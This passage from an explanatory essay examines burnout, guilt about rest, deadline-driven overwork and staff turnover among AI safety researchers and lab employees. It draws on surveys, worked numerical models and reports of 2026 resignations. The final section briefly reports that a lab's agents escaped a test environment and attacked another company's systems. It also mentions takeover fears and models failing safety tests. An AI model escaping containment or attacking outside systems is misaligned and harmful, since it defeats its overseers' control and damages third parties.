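He becomes slightly more exhausted, although he believes in the work as strongly as she does and each kind of passion has the same effect on both of them. With these numbers, a mission does harm if the increase in obsessive passion is more than a third larger than the increase in harmonious passion. A survey of a lab with equal numbers of people like him and people like her would find almost no average effect (−0.005). The lab's managers might conclude that mission doesn't matter, even though it was helping half of their staff and harming the other half.

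In Choi and colleagues' sample, calling was more strongly linked to harmonious passion (0.80) than to obsessive passion (0.66). Putting those figures into the same sum gives −0.12, so a calling would mildly protect those workers from exhaustion if the invented effects were correct. But the sample was of ordinary American employees, who may differ from lab staff. Choi and colleagues suspect that competitive workplaces, high demands and perfectionism push people with a calling towards obsessive passion, and frontier labs are competitive and demanding. They did not test this, and their survey did not measure exhaustion.

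### Which came first

A sense of calling can be associated with low burnout without preventing it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a burned-out nurse may stop thinking of nursing as her calling. A nurse who becomes cynical about her work will almost certainly lose some of that sense.

Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors with a calling and 100 without, and understaffing burns out 30 in each group. Half of the 30 burned-out doctors with a calling then lose it. In a survey taken afterward, 15 of the 85 doctors with a calling (18%) would be burned out, compared with 45 of the 115 without one (39%). A calling would seem to halve the risk of burnout, even though it had no effect.

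Telling these explanations apart takes repeated surveys of the same people. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 470 nurses at one Chinese hospital three times, six months apart, for *Longitudinal Associations Among Workplace Social Capital, Career Calling and Work Engagement*. Nurses with a stronger calling at one survey tended to be more engaged at the next, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier engagement (coefficients of 0.21 over the first six months and 0.46 over the second). But engaged nurses also tended to report a stronger calling six months later (0.22 both times).

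Calling and engagement may therefore strengthen each other. If so, anything that makes people less engaged, including burnout, could weaken their calling. Sun and colleagues did not measure burnout, so its effect on calling is an inference. Their method also cannot fully separate changes within each nurse from lasting differences between nurses. A cheerful nurse may score high on both calling and engagement every time, without either one affecting the other.

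Nearly all of this research omits people who have left. The teachers in Zhao and colleagues' survey had taught for almost 18 years on average, so the survey included few who gave up early. Sun and colleagues excluded nurses on sick leave, who may be among the most exhausted. If burned-out people with a calling leave faster than others, perhaps because disappointment hits them harder, studying only those who remain will make callings look safer than they are. If they stay longer, as the Israeli physicians' answers suggest they might, callings will look more dangerous than they are.

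In the hospital example, suppose instead that nobody loses a calling, but 10 of the 30 burned-out doctors with a calling resign, as do 20 of the 30 without one. Of the doctors who remain, 22% of those with a calling are burned out (20 of 90), compared with 12.5% of the others (10 of 80). This time a calling seems to nearly double the risk, though again it had no effect on who burned out. An AI lab that surveyed only its current staff could wrongly conclude either that a calling protects against burnout or that it causes it.

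### Adjusting for working hours

Researchers often adjust for working hours, so that they compare people who work equally long weeks. This makes sense if the employer sets the hours. Suppose that people with a strong sense of mission tend to join labs that demand long hours, and would work the same hours there even if they stopped believing in the mission. Without the adjustment, researchers would wrongly attribute burnout caused by the long hours to the sense of mission.

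The same adjustment is misleading if people work longer because of their mission. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a one-point rise in sense of mission lowers exhaustion by 0.20 directly but adds eight hours to the working week, and that each extra hour raises exhaustion by 0.03. The extra hours add 0.24, so the mission raises exhaustion by 0.04 overall. A study that compared people with equal hours would leave out the harm from the extra hours, so its estimate would be −0.20 and the mission would look protective.

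Matching people on hours has a further problem. A woman who works 80 hours a week without believing in the mission must have some other reason, such as fear of a bad performance review or of falling behind, and that fear may exhaust her too. A colleague who works 80 hours out of conviction may look well next to her, but partly because the comparison group is unhappy.

The right figure depends on who is using it. A lab that wants to know whether appeals to its mission are harming staff needs the overall effect, including that of any extra hours the appeals produce. An engineer who has already limited herself to 45 hours a week mostly needs the effect with hours held constant, because her sense of mission can no longer make her work longer, though it can still keep her awake at night.

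## How belief in civilisation-scale stakes could add to the risk

Some people in AI safety think that humanity could die out if their field fails, and some of them expect the outcome to be clear within a few years. Zookeepers and church ministers may feel as strong a duty to their work as any AI researcher, but few of them believe the stakes are that high. This belief could cause strain that would not show up in studies of ordinary callings.

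The evidence is mostly testimony. Before interviewing Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. They said people often feel a high when they first take these risks seriously, because they have found something important to do. Some then enter a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which they keep checking the news and feel that they can't slow down. Those who stay in the field longer may swing between sprints and crashes. Therapists see only people who seek help, though, so they can't say how many others hold the same beliefs without this distress.

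### Guilt about rest

One respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Reducing the risk of extinction has no point of completion like shipping a product, which lets an engineer feel finished at least for a while. Time off can then feel like something taken from other people, and feeling guilty about resting makes it less restful.

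Simple arithmetic can make the guilt worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,100 people in AI safety each work 2,000 hours a year, and that a year of their combined work lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, or about 3.6 for every hour worked. Someone who accepted this calculation would conclude that taking a three-hour evening off leads to about 11 more deaths in expectation.

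Not every hour of work is equally useful. In the munitions factory, hours beyond about 63 a week added nothing to output, and a tired evaluator's mistakes could likewise cancel out her extra hours. Greenberg divides what a person achieves into the time spent, the output per hour and the importance of the task. He thinks people who already work hard often gain least by adding time. But knowing this does not always help. Rodriguez said accepting her human limits was a useful first step, yet she still could not feel about rest the way she thought she should.

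The guilt may also come less from concern for humanity than it seems. Rodriguez said she had always explained her wish to work harder by the good it would do, but that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her. She linked her guilt to feeling special, as one of the few people who might make a difference. Greenberg suspects some people compete over who can push themselves hardest because they believe their community admires it. Junior lawyers and bankers have similar motives without any belief about extinction.

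Greenberg thinks utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about the greatest total well-being, is more likely to exhaust its followers than an outlook that values friendship and pleasure for their own sake. A strict utilitarian has to justify dinner with a friend by its effect on her own work. Greenberg suggests that people who neglect the other things they value feel increasingly drawn to them, and that this conflict is one cause of burnout. He presents this as his own view, and his survey did not compare utilitarians with anyone else.

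### The sense of a deadline

People can pace themselves through a long career more easily than through one they expect to end soon. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters shortened their estimates of how long it will take to build transformative AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

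Experts disagree widely about when AI will reach such milestones as superintelligence and full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Because these are different milestones, the gap between the dates exaggerates the disagreement. Both also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's estimate was about 20% and Kokotajlo's was above 50%. A researcher who trusts Kokotajlo might plan for a year of work, while one who trusts Erdil should probably plan for more than a decade.

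Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, writes that top researchers in industry often tell him AI will be better than them at their jobs in a few years. Someone who believes this may think she has only those years left to do work that counts. Lambert agrees that models will soon surpass humans at some kinds of engineering, but he does not expect this to change the nature of the models much. He also expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution. If he is right, working to exhaustion is a poor way to prepare, because tired people can often still do routine tasks after they have stopped having good ideas.

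In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) addressed what he called widespread anxiety among AI researchers. He argued that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could reassure a doctoral student worried about her career, but it would do little for a colleague who fears an AI takeover.

Urgency can also harm people by leading to bad management. In the summer of 2026, some early-career people on a residency at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area office shared by many AI safety organisations, found that senior colleagues communicated poorly and left expectations unclear. One participant noticed that some people were very sharp in an emergency but much less reliable with ordinary tasks. A field that treats everything as an emergency may reward people for handling crises and neglect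 whether they do routine work well. Junior staff would then lose clear goals and regular feedback, which are job resources, even if their hours stayed the same. However, these are impressions from one programme, and plenty of small organisations have poor managers without believing in any emergency.

### Whether a short deadline justifies overwork

Some researchers defend very long hours by arguing that little time is left. According to the investor Elad Gil, researchers have reasoned that if they have 18 months, each week is 2% of their remaining output. The correct figure is about 1.3%, because 18 months is 78 weeks.

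A week off would make up for the lost work if it made the researcher 1.3% more productive over the other 77 weeks, or about 40 extra minutes of work in a 50-hour week, even though the loss still looks large under the correct figure. A person who is already making mistakes from tiredness could plausibly gain much more than that.

The larger risk is that someone working at full speed will have to stop altogether. Suppose, using invented numbers, a researcher working at a faster pace produces 62 units of output a month and has a 4% chance each month of dropping out. At a slower pace, she would produce 50 units and have a 1% chance. Her expected output over n months is 62 × (1 − 0.96ⁿ) / 0.04 at the faster pace and 50 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 0.01 at the slower one.

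| Months until the deadline | Output at the faster pace | Output at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 337 | 293 |
| 12 | 600 | 568 |
| 16 | 743 | 743 |
| 18 | 807 | 827 |
| 36 | 1,193 | 1,518 |

The faster pace is better for a deadline six months away and much worse for one three years away. The two are equally good at about 16 months, so the slower pace is slightly better at the 18 months that Gil's researchers had in mind.

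The result depends heavily on the dropout rates. At 4% a month, 39% of people drop out within a year, compared with 11% at 1% a month. About 1.2% of staff resigned each month at SoftTech, the software company whose resignations Trinkenreich, Santos and Stol tracked. Resigning is different from burning out, but this suggests 1% is reasonable for ordinary conditions. Nobody has measured the rate among people who work 80 hours a week at a lab. If it were 2%, the faster pace would stay ahead for about four years.

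The model also leaves out any slowdown among people who have not dropped out. If fatigue cut output at the faster pace by 1% a month, the two paces would be level after about a year. But exhaustion takes time to build up, so a real team might lose almost nobody in the first two months. That would strengthen the case for a short sprint before a fixed date, provided people could rest afterwards.

This also assumes that nobody replaces the researcher who drops out. If a lab could replace people immediately, it would always get more work from the faster pace, whatever happened to those who left. With these numbers, the faster pace yields less work in the long run if finding and training a replacement takes more than about nine months. A lab's interests can therefore differ from those of its staff, especially staff whose skills are easy to find.

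Finally, nobody knows the deadline. Suppose a researcher thinks she is equally likely to have 6 months or 36. Her expected output is 765 units at the faster pace and 905 at the slower one, because burning out would lose her far more over 36 months than working faster would gain her over 6. She would need to be about 88% sure of the 6-month deadline for the faster pace to have the higher expected output.

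She might reply that work matters more if the deadline is close, because fewer people will have had time to help. That is reasonable, but if the two cases are equally likely, each unit of work in the six-month case would have to be worth more than seven times as much. She could also change pace as the evidence changes, which is much easier if she has not already burned out.

### Responsibility without control

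In the job demands-resources model, hard work does less damage to people who have some control over it. A safety researcher may largely control her own experiments but have almost no influence over what she cares about most, because rival companies, governments and her own executives will make the decisions. The therapists told Rodriguez that some patients become hopeless, or even nihilistic, when they realise the problem is harder than they had thought.

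Employees can also suffer moral distress over their companies' decisions. The closest research is on staff who try to prevent bias in AI systems. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI and found emotional and moral fatigue. The interviewees often had to justify attention to fairness in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Their intentions to design responsibly weakened as development sped up, and many said their organisations did little to enforce ethical standards.

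The people Malone-Gawu interviewed were worried about unfair decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, and nothing in their accounts depended on a belief that civilisation was at risk. Being responsible for a problem without having the authority to fix it may be enough to wear people down. Nine interviews cannot show how common such fatigue is, though, and her study was about bias and did not measure burnout.

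Higher stakes could make that conflict more painful. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic's alignment-science lead put the odds of AI killing humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying to a colleague who had just resigned over the danger, and he was still working at the company. Staff who hold such views may feel complicit if they stay and useless if they leave. Or they may feel that a lab is the best place to reduce the danger, in which case staying would cause them little moral distress.

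Working on the problem also seems to ease anxiety. In Greenberg's survey, people said that theirs fell once they started, even in a small way. A couple of respondents complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them answer that it had helped. One explanation is that these people would have worried about AI in any job, and that doing something about it was easier than dreading it. The right comparison would be with people who have the same fears but work on something else. The survey may also have missed people whose anxiety got worse and who left.

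### Fear of what they are building

Lab employees have more direct reasons for fear than most people. Axios describes an Anthropic data scientist who watches rapidly improving models all day, sometimes "mesmerized, even spooked". People at the big labs work with models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months in advance. If they cannot discuss what they have seen, they may worry about it with little support from friends outside the company.

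Fear can stop people recovering from work by making them vigilant. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about a friend who flies regularly but remains terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather constantly before each trip and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks. A researcher who reads every alarming post about AI before bed may sustain her fear in a similar way, and she doesn't psychologically detach from work while she is reading.

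Flying is safe, as Rodriguez noted, while advanced AI may not be. A therapist who asks a patient who fears AI to reconsider the evidence may therefore not help, because the patient has probably studied it for years. Greenberg replies that checking on the danger does not reduce it, whether or not the fear is justified. He roughly guesses that at least 97% of the time, a worrying article only reminds people of something they already knew.

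Fear may still be a minor cause of burnout compared with guilt or overwork. When Greenberg's team asked respondents to describe their challenges in their own words, only about 9% mentioned death. Anxious people may also be drawn to frightening subjects. Greenberg describes himself as a lifelong worrier who used to find it hard to relax at weekends, and someone like that might have found plenty to fear in another profession.

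### When colleagues are also friends and housemates

In the Bay Area, a person can work on AI safety, have lunch with colleagues who discuss it and go home to housemates who work on it too. One member of the Constellation residency arrived with good connections in the field and was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, went back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the safety work they had been doing. Another participant, who described the case, did not think workload alone explained it.

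Working hours can understate the strain of such a life. Someone who spends 45 hours a week at her desk and another 20 discussing AI over meals and at parties may rarely stop thinking about work, even though her evenings are officially free. A senior programme manager in the field suggested that burnout may be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. Greenberg, who lives in New York, said he had been shocked on visits to the Bay Area by how hard it was to talk about anything but AI, even at social events.

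Disagreements can also do more harm when colleagues are friends. The therapists said that some patients could no longer relate well to close friends because they disagreed about how soon superintelligence would arrive, or whether it was right to work at a frontier lab. Unlike in most jobs, a disagreement about strategy can imply that a friend is helping to cause a catastrophe. A person whose friends and housemates all work in the field could also lose much of her social life by leaving it, which may make her slower to admit that she needs a break.

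The resident who burned out had trouble separating work from personal life before the programme began, so the surroundings may have worsened an existing problem. Many people also find it a relief to be among others who share their concerns. Some of the therapists' patients have relatives who consider them alarmists or think they have joined a cult. Researchers in Australia and New Zealand, where there are few jobs in the field, often reported loneliness. Most people in AI safety probably benefit from having friends at work, as long as they also have some friends who prefer to talk about other subjects.

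### Aid workers and activists

Researchers have collected better data on other people who work for causes they consider urgent. The most useful study, published in 2012, followed international aid workers before and after they went abroad. Barbara Lopes Cardozo and colleagues recruited 212 people from 19 organisations. Before deployment, 10.4% had symptoms of depression and 3.8% had symptoms of anxiety. On their return, the figures were 19.5% and 11.8%. Three to six months later, fewer had symptoms of anxiety, but 20.1% had symptoms of depression.

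The aid workers were fairly healthy at the start, so the rise in depression is unlikely to mean only that aid work attracts depressed people. It lasted for months after they came home, so a short break might not be enough for someone who has burned out in AI. However, about a quarter of the group had dropped out by the last survey, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who stayed.

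In one study of aid workers, those who faced more chronic stress during deployment were more likely to become exhausted, and those with more social support had less depression. The study did not test whether the most committed workers did better or worse. Many aid workers also face danger and see suffering at first hand, which people testing language models in an office do not.

In a larger survey of 1,980 aid workers, published in 2019, Liza Jachens and colleagues found that about a third had high emotional exhaustion but only about a tenth felt strongly detached from the people they served. A sense of mission could explain this difference if it protected people from cynicism but not from exhaustion. The difference might also appear if cynical people had already left.

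Human rights advocates may be a closer match for safety researchers, since many of them write reports and lobby governments that ignore them. In a 2015 study, Amy Joscelyne and colleagues surveyed 346 current and former advocates online and found that 19.4% met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder and 14.7% for depression. Perfectionism predicted more severe symptoms of both, and those with less confidence in their own effectiveness had more symptoms of depression.

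Those two findings fit what Greenberg's respondents said about guilt and what the therapists said about powerlessness. But all the advocates worked for an important cause, and the perfectionists among them still fared worse than the others, so the standards people set for themselves may matter more than how important their work is. Depression can also lower people's confidence in what they achieve.

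Activists often blame their burnout on the culture of their movements. In 2015 Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski reported on interviews with 22 American social justice and human rights activists who had all burned out. Many described a culture of martyrdom, in which looking after oneself seemed self-indulgent. These interviews cannot show that such a culture causes burnout, because activists who stayed well might have described their movements in the same way. But if the culture is partly responsible, activists could change it without caring any less about their cause.

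### Whether the stakes are to blame

Greenberg said that believing one's work matters for civilisation can also give life meaning and connect people to a community. Studies of ordinary callings generally find slightly less strain among people who have one. Earlier generations also lived with the prospect of catastrophe. Greenberg's grandfather fought in the Second World War believing, with good reason, that the Nazis might take over the world. Such fear does not always disable people, though Greenberg pointed out that some people in the past coped with it much better than others.

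Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may change careers, work very hard and sleep badly, all because of that belief. If so, the belief partly explains the link between long hours and anxiety in this field, and shortening the working week might reduce anxiety less than the link suggests. Trying to make staff care less could reduce their anxiety, but they would probably also do less work.

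Those who doubt that burnout in this field is special have argued that people may blame the stakes too readily because that explanation is flattering. Employers also have a motive to prefer it, since they can't change the stakes but could do something about a disorganised manager or a three-month contract. The explanation could still be true, and believing that the stakes are so high could plausibly make people feel guilty about resting and have trouble switching off.

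The shift in forecasts in November 2026 could help distinguish these explanations. An institute that surveyed its staff regularly that autumn could compare people who shortened their timelines with teammates who did not. If only the first group began sleeping worse while working the same hours, the belief itself would be a likely cause. If both groups' sleep worsened equally, a shared factor such as workload would be the better explanation.

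## Why people leave AI labs, and what turnover does to safety work

Most of the researchers who publicly quit AI labs in 2026 did not cite exhaustion. Some moved to a rival for more money or computing power. Others had stopped trusting their leaders, objected to what the company was building, or thought they could do more good elsewhere. Shorter hours, which might have kept a worn-out engineer, would not have kept someone who thought her employer was endangering the world.

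### The reasons people give

Lilian Weng gave the clearest health reason when she left Thinking Machines Lab in July. According to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, she felt guilty when she tried to rest while colleagues rushed to release the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download). She considered a narrower role there but decided it was not a fit. A day after she stepped down, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining to work on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI.

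Her illness may have been serious even though she returned quickly. She had said she wanted to stay in AI and do something "more predictable", and a research post spares her the burdens of being a co-founder. But she chose to work on one of the most competitive problems in the field, at a company where a former employee described working at least 70 hours most weeks. Whether the move helped her health depends on her hours and duties, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

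Better offers explain many other moves. Three founding members of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI in January, and a former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff attributed the departures mostly to money. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) adds that young labs may struggle to get enough processors, and that an unclear product plan had frustrated some staff. By May, 13 of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members had left.

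*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar mix of reasons from five current and former employees: cash offers, shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. Some long-serving staff had joined a research lab and ended up building products. Of those who left in the previous year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so most stayed in the industry rather than leaving it to rest.

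The belief that AI will soon transform the world can lead people to change jobs for money. Some researchers told Axios that they saw less and less time left to earn a premium for their skills, because AI may take over much of their work. People who expect that have good reason to take the best offer now.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February because she distrusted its leaders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that OpenAI might break its promises about how it would use that record to sell advertising. She did not think advertising itself was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*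 treats her loss of trust as her main point.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after about four months, had a broader objection. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining research, which makes models more capable. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to build it first because no one else would act responsibly.

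Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic's safeguards team in February is harder to classify, because his letter to colleagues could describe moral distress, a change of vocation or both. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organisation. He did not name a particular decision that made him leave, and he also wanted to write poetry.

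In October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. Their reasons, according to Huxiu's Chinese account of the interviews, included fear of losing control of the technology, opposition to military work, and a belief that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company. Coxon, one of the eight, said a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the coming year had settled his decision to leave. Some people in the conversation no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time.

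Another of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 after trying to change it from within. He said its leaders were very good at listening to people and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left the same year and later founded AVERI to audit AI companies' safeguards, because he did not want the companies to assess themselves.

These categories overlap, and workload can contribute to a loss of trust. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October. He praised his colleagues but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had overseen safety reports for a dozen model releases, and Huxiu adds that he and his colleagues had little time even to think about fundamental changes.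 OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models. The schedule Robinson described could both tire people and convince them that the company was careless, though he did not say that he was burned out.

Burnout includes cynicism as well as exhaustion, so a burned-out person may start to see her managers as dishonest. But arguing with managers who really are dishonest can also exhaust a person. A resignation letter written at the end cannot show whether the exhaustion or the distrust came first.

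Public resignations also don't show how common each reason is. A researcher who leaves because they think the public is in danger has a strong motive to publish an essay about it. Someone who leaves because they are tired, or for twice the pay, has much less reason to publish one and may not want a future employer to know why they left. Exhaustion could therefore be a more common reason than the best-known cases suggest.

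### Retention at the main labs

The newest turnover figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical talent. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and counted how many people each company hired for every one who left. The newest retention rates for the main labs appear to be older, and come from the annual report on technology hiring by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they show the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later.

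| Lab | Still there after two years | Equivalent share leaving each year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

The figures in the last column come from Zeki and cover the third quarter of 2026 for DeepMind and 2025 for the others. The yearly shares were calculated as if people left at a steady rate. SoftTech, the software company where Trinkenreich, Santos and Stol tracked resignations, was losing staff at a rate of about 14% a year. Turnover at Anthropic and OpenAI was not unusual by that standard.

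The number of hires per departure is a poor measure of retention because growth inflates it. Suppose two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, but one grows by 20% and the other by 150%. The first makes 3 hires per departure and the second makes 16. In general, the ratio is 1 + g/d, where g is the growth rate and d is the share of staff who leave.

Dividing each lab's growth rate by its ratio gives a rough departure rate. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If those averages held in 2025, departures came to about 7% of the staff Anthropic had at the start of the year (1.52/21) and 21% of OpenAI's (0.97/4.7). Anthropic still did better, but by a factor of three rather than the four suggested by the raw ratios.

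The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Meta had the lowest retention of the four labs in SignalFire's May 2025 report. Three months later, SignalFire ranked Meta ahead of the other big technology companies because Meta had hired two engineers for each one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for their retention to be assessed reliably.

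Both firms gain from publishing striking numbers. SignalFire invests in startups that compete for the same engineers, and its report promotes Beacon, the platform it uses to track people's careers. Zeki gave its analysis exclusively to Fortune, whose coverage publicized Zeki to potential clients. This does not suggest that either firm invented its results, but outsiders cannot check how they classified people. A researcher on sick leave probably still looks employed in public records, and one who resigned to rest may not update her profile for months.

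Neither set of figures separates safety researchers from other staff, or people who left because they were tired from those who left for a better offer. A lab could lose half its safety researchers without much change in its overall turnover rate.

### Why exhausted people stay

A company can keep most of its staff while many of them are burned out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are burned out. If 20% of them resign in a year, along with 8% of the others, the lab keeps about 88% of its staff. If half of the burned-out employees who would have resigned stay because their shares are valuable, retention rises to about 91%, but the lab has 30 more burned-out people at work.

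Shares tie people to a company because they usually vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An engineer with $6 million of shares that will vest evenly over the next two years gains $750,000 by staying one more quarter. She faces almost the same choice when that quarter ends, so she could easily stay the full two years without ever deciding to.

The tie was especially strong for early employees of Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by spring 2026 people expected it to reach $900 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth about $22 million at the second, before dilution from new shares. SignalFire's 80% retention figure covers many of these early employees, although most of the increase in value came after its two-year window.

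Equity can also draw people away. Google and Meta have offered researchers packages that turn into cash within months, so a rival can sometimes replace what a person would lose by resigning. Staff with valuable shares but no offer from a rival may have the most reason to stay.

OpenAI once used equity to restrain criticism as well. Departing staff had to sign a promise not to disparage the company or risk losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign but kept his equity in the end. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public in 2024. Until then, some people who left in distress over the company's conduct had a financial reason to keep quiet about it.

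People who leave AI labs give up more than money. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that outside a lab he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying at a lab was one way to cope with powerlessness, since people there could at least watch the next model being trained. He also said that Anthropic staff called themselves "ants" and would readily move to a duller or lower-status job for the company's mission.

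A sense of mission can keep tired people in their jobs. It may have done so among Israeli physicians, whose sense of calling was associated with fewer thoughts of leaving but hardly any less burnout. It can also lead people to leave once they stop believing the company serves the mission. For some people, a mission outweighs money. The Star reports that many staff at Britain's AI Security Institute turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for jobs that, outside the senior leadership, pay no more than £145,000 a year.

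### What safety work loses when someone leaves

Much of what a safety researcher knows is not written down. The person who built a test for deception may know that it gives false alarms when a prompt is too long, or that last spring's result depended on one badly worded question. A successor can read the code and still take weeks to discover this. If the next release is ten days away, she may have to rely on a test result that her predecessor would have questioned.

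SignalFire's retention rates give a sense of how often a lab might lose the people who understand a test. If two people understand it, and one leaving doesn't affect whether the other does, then at OpenAI's rate there is a 45% chance that both are still there after two years and an 11% chance that neither is. At Anthropic's rate, the chances are 64% and 4%.

Colleagues often leave together, though, which makes a lab more likely to lose everyone who understands a particular piece of work. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon followed. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left. A lab can also break up a team without anyone resigning. DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work during the previous year.

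Open-source software offers some evidence of what happens to projects when key people leave. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues reported in 2019 that 16% of the 1,932 popular projects they studied had at some point lost all their core developers. Only 41% of those projects survived by attracting new core developers. Unlike a volunteer project, a lab can assign someone to take over abandoned work, but it may prefer to assign that person to something newer.

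Losing a senior person can also make the people around her less productive. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after 112 eminent life scientists died while still active, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Deaths make a useful test because they are seldom caused by a failing project, as resignations can be. But a death is also a more complete loss than a resignation, since a researcher who changes labs can still answer some questions.

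Mentoring is hard to replace in AI safety because the field already lacks experienced people. When MATS interviewed hiring managers and funders in late 2025, it found that organisations were looking mainly for senior staff who could work almost independently. When a senior researcher leaves, her organisation also loses the time she would have spent training someone to that level. The effect may not show for a year or two, when the people she would have trained are still not ready to lead a project.

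A departure can also weaken opposition inside the company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers so scarce that executives have to listen to them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to supporting bills on transparency in Illinois and independent audits in California.

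OpenAI said instead that its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. Executives also faced a growing political backlash, so the researchers may have been pushing the company in a direction it was already going. The researchers' influence also has limits. In the same week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The Decoder reported that when staff objected to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, Sam Altman told them they did not get to "weigh in" on particular military operations.

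The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, but that if those who care most leave first, the ones who remain complain less. A single resignation over safety might strengthen the colleagues who stay by making their own threat to leave believable, while a dozen could remove everyone senior enough to delay a launch.

### The Superalignment team

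OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. People familiar with the team's work later told Fortune that the team never received that share.

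Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its members among other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that by August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Kokotajlo, one of those who had left, said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

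That phrase could describe burnout, which includes a feeling that one's efforts achieve nothing, but it could equally describe a sound judgement that the company would not change. Leike's complaints about computing power and priorities fit the second reading, as does his immediate move to lead similar research at Anthropic. The team faced heavy job demands and, by its leader's account, had too few resources to meet them. People in that position may become exhausted, or they may leave before that happens.

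John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment research, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Jeff Wu, who had spent six years at OpenAI and worked on the Superalignment team, also joined Anthropic that year and later left. OpenAI also set up a mission alignment team, with the broader job of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, but dismantled it in February 2026, according to Axios.

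OpenAI continued to do safety work after the break-up of 2024. Its researchers published influential studies of how to monitor a model's written reasoning, and in September 2026 the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. Staff there still had the skill to find the problem and enough influence to stop a release. That same summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. These events are hard to attribute to the break-up because two years of new staff, new models and outside pressure came in between.

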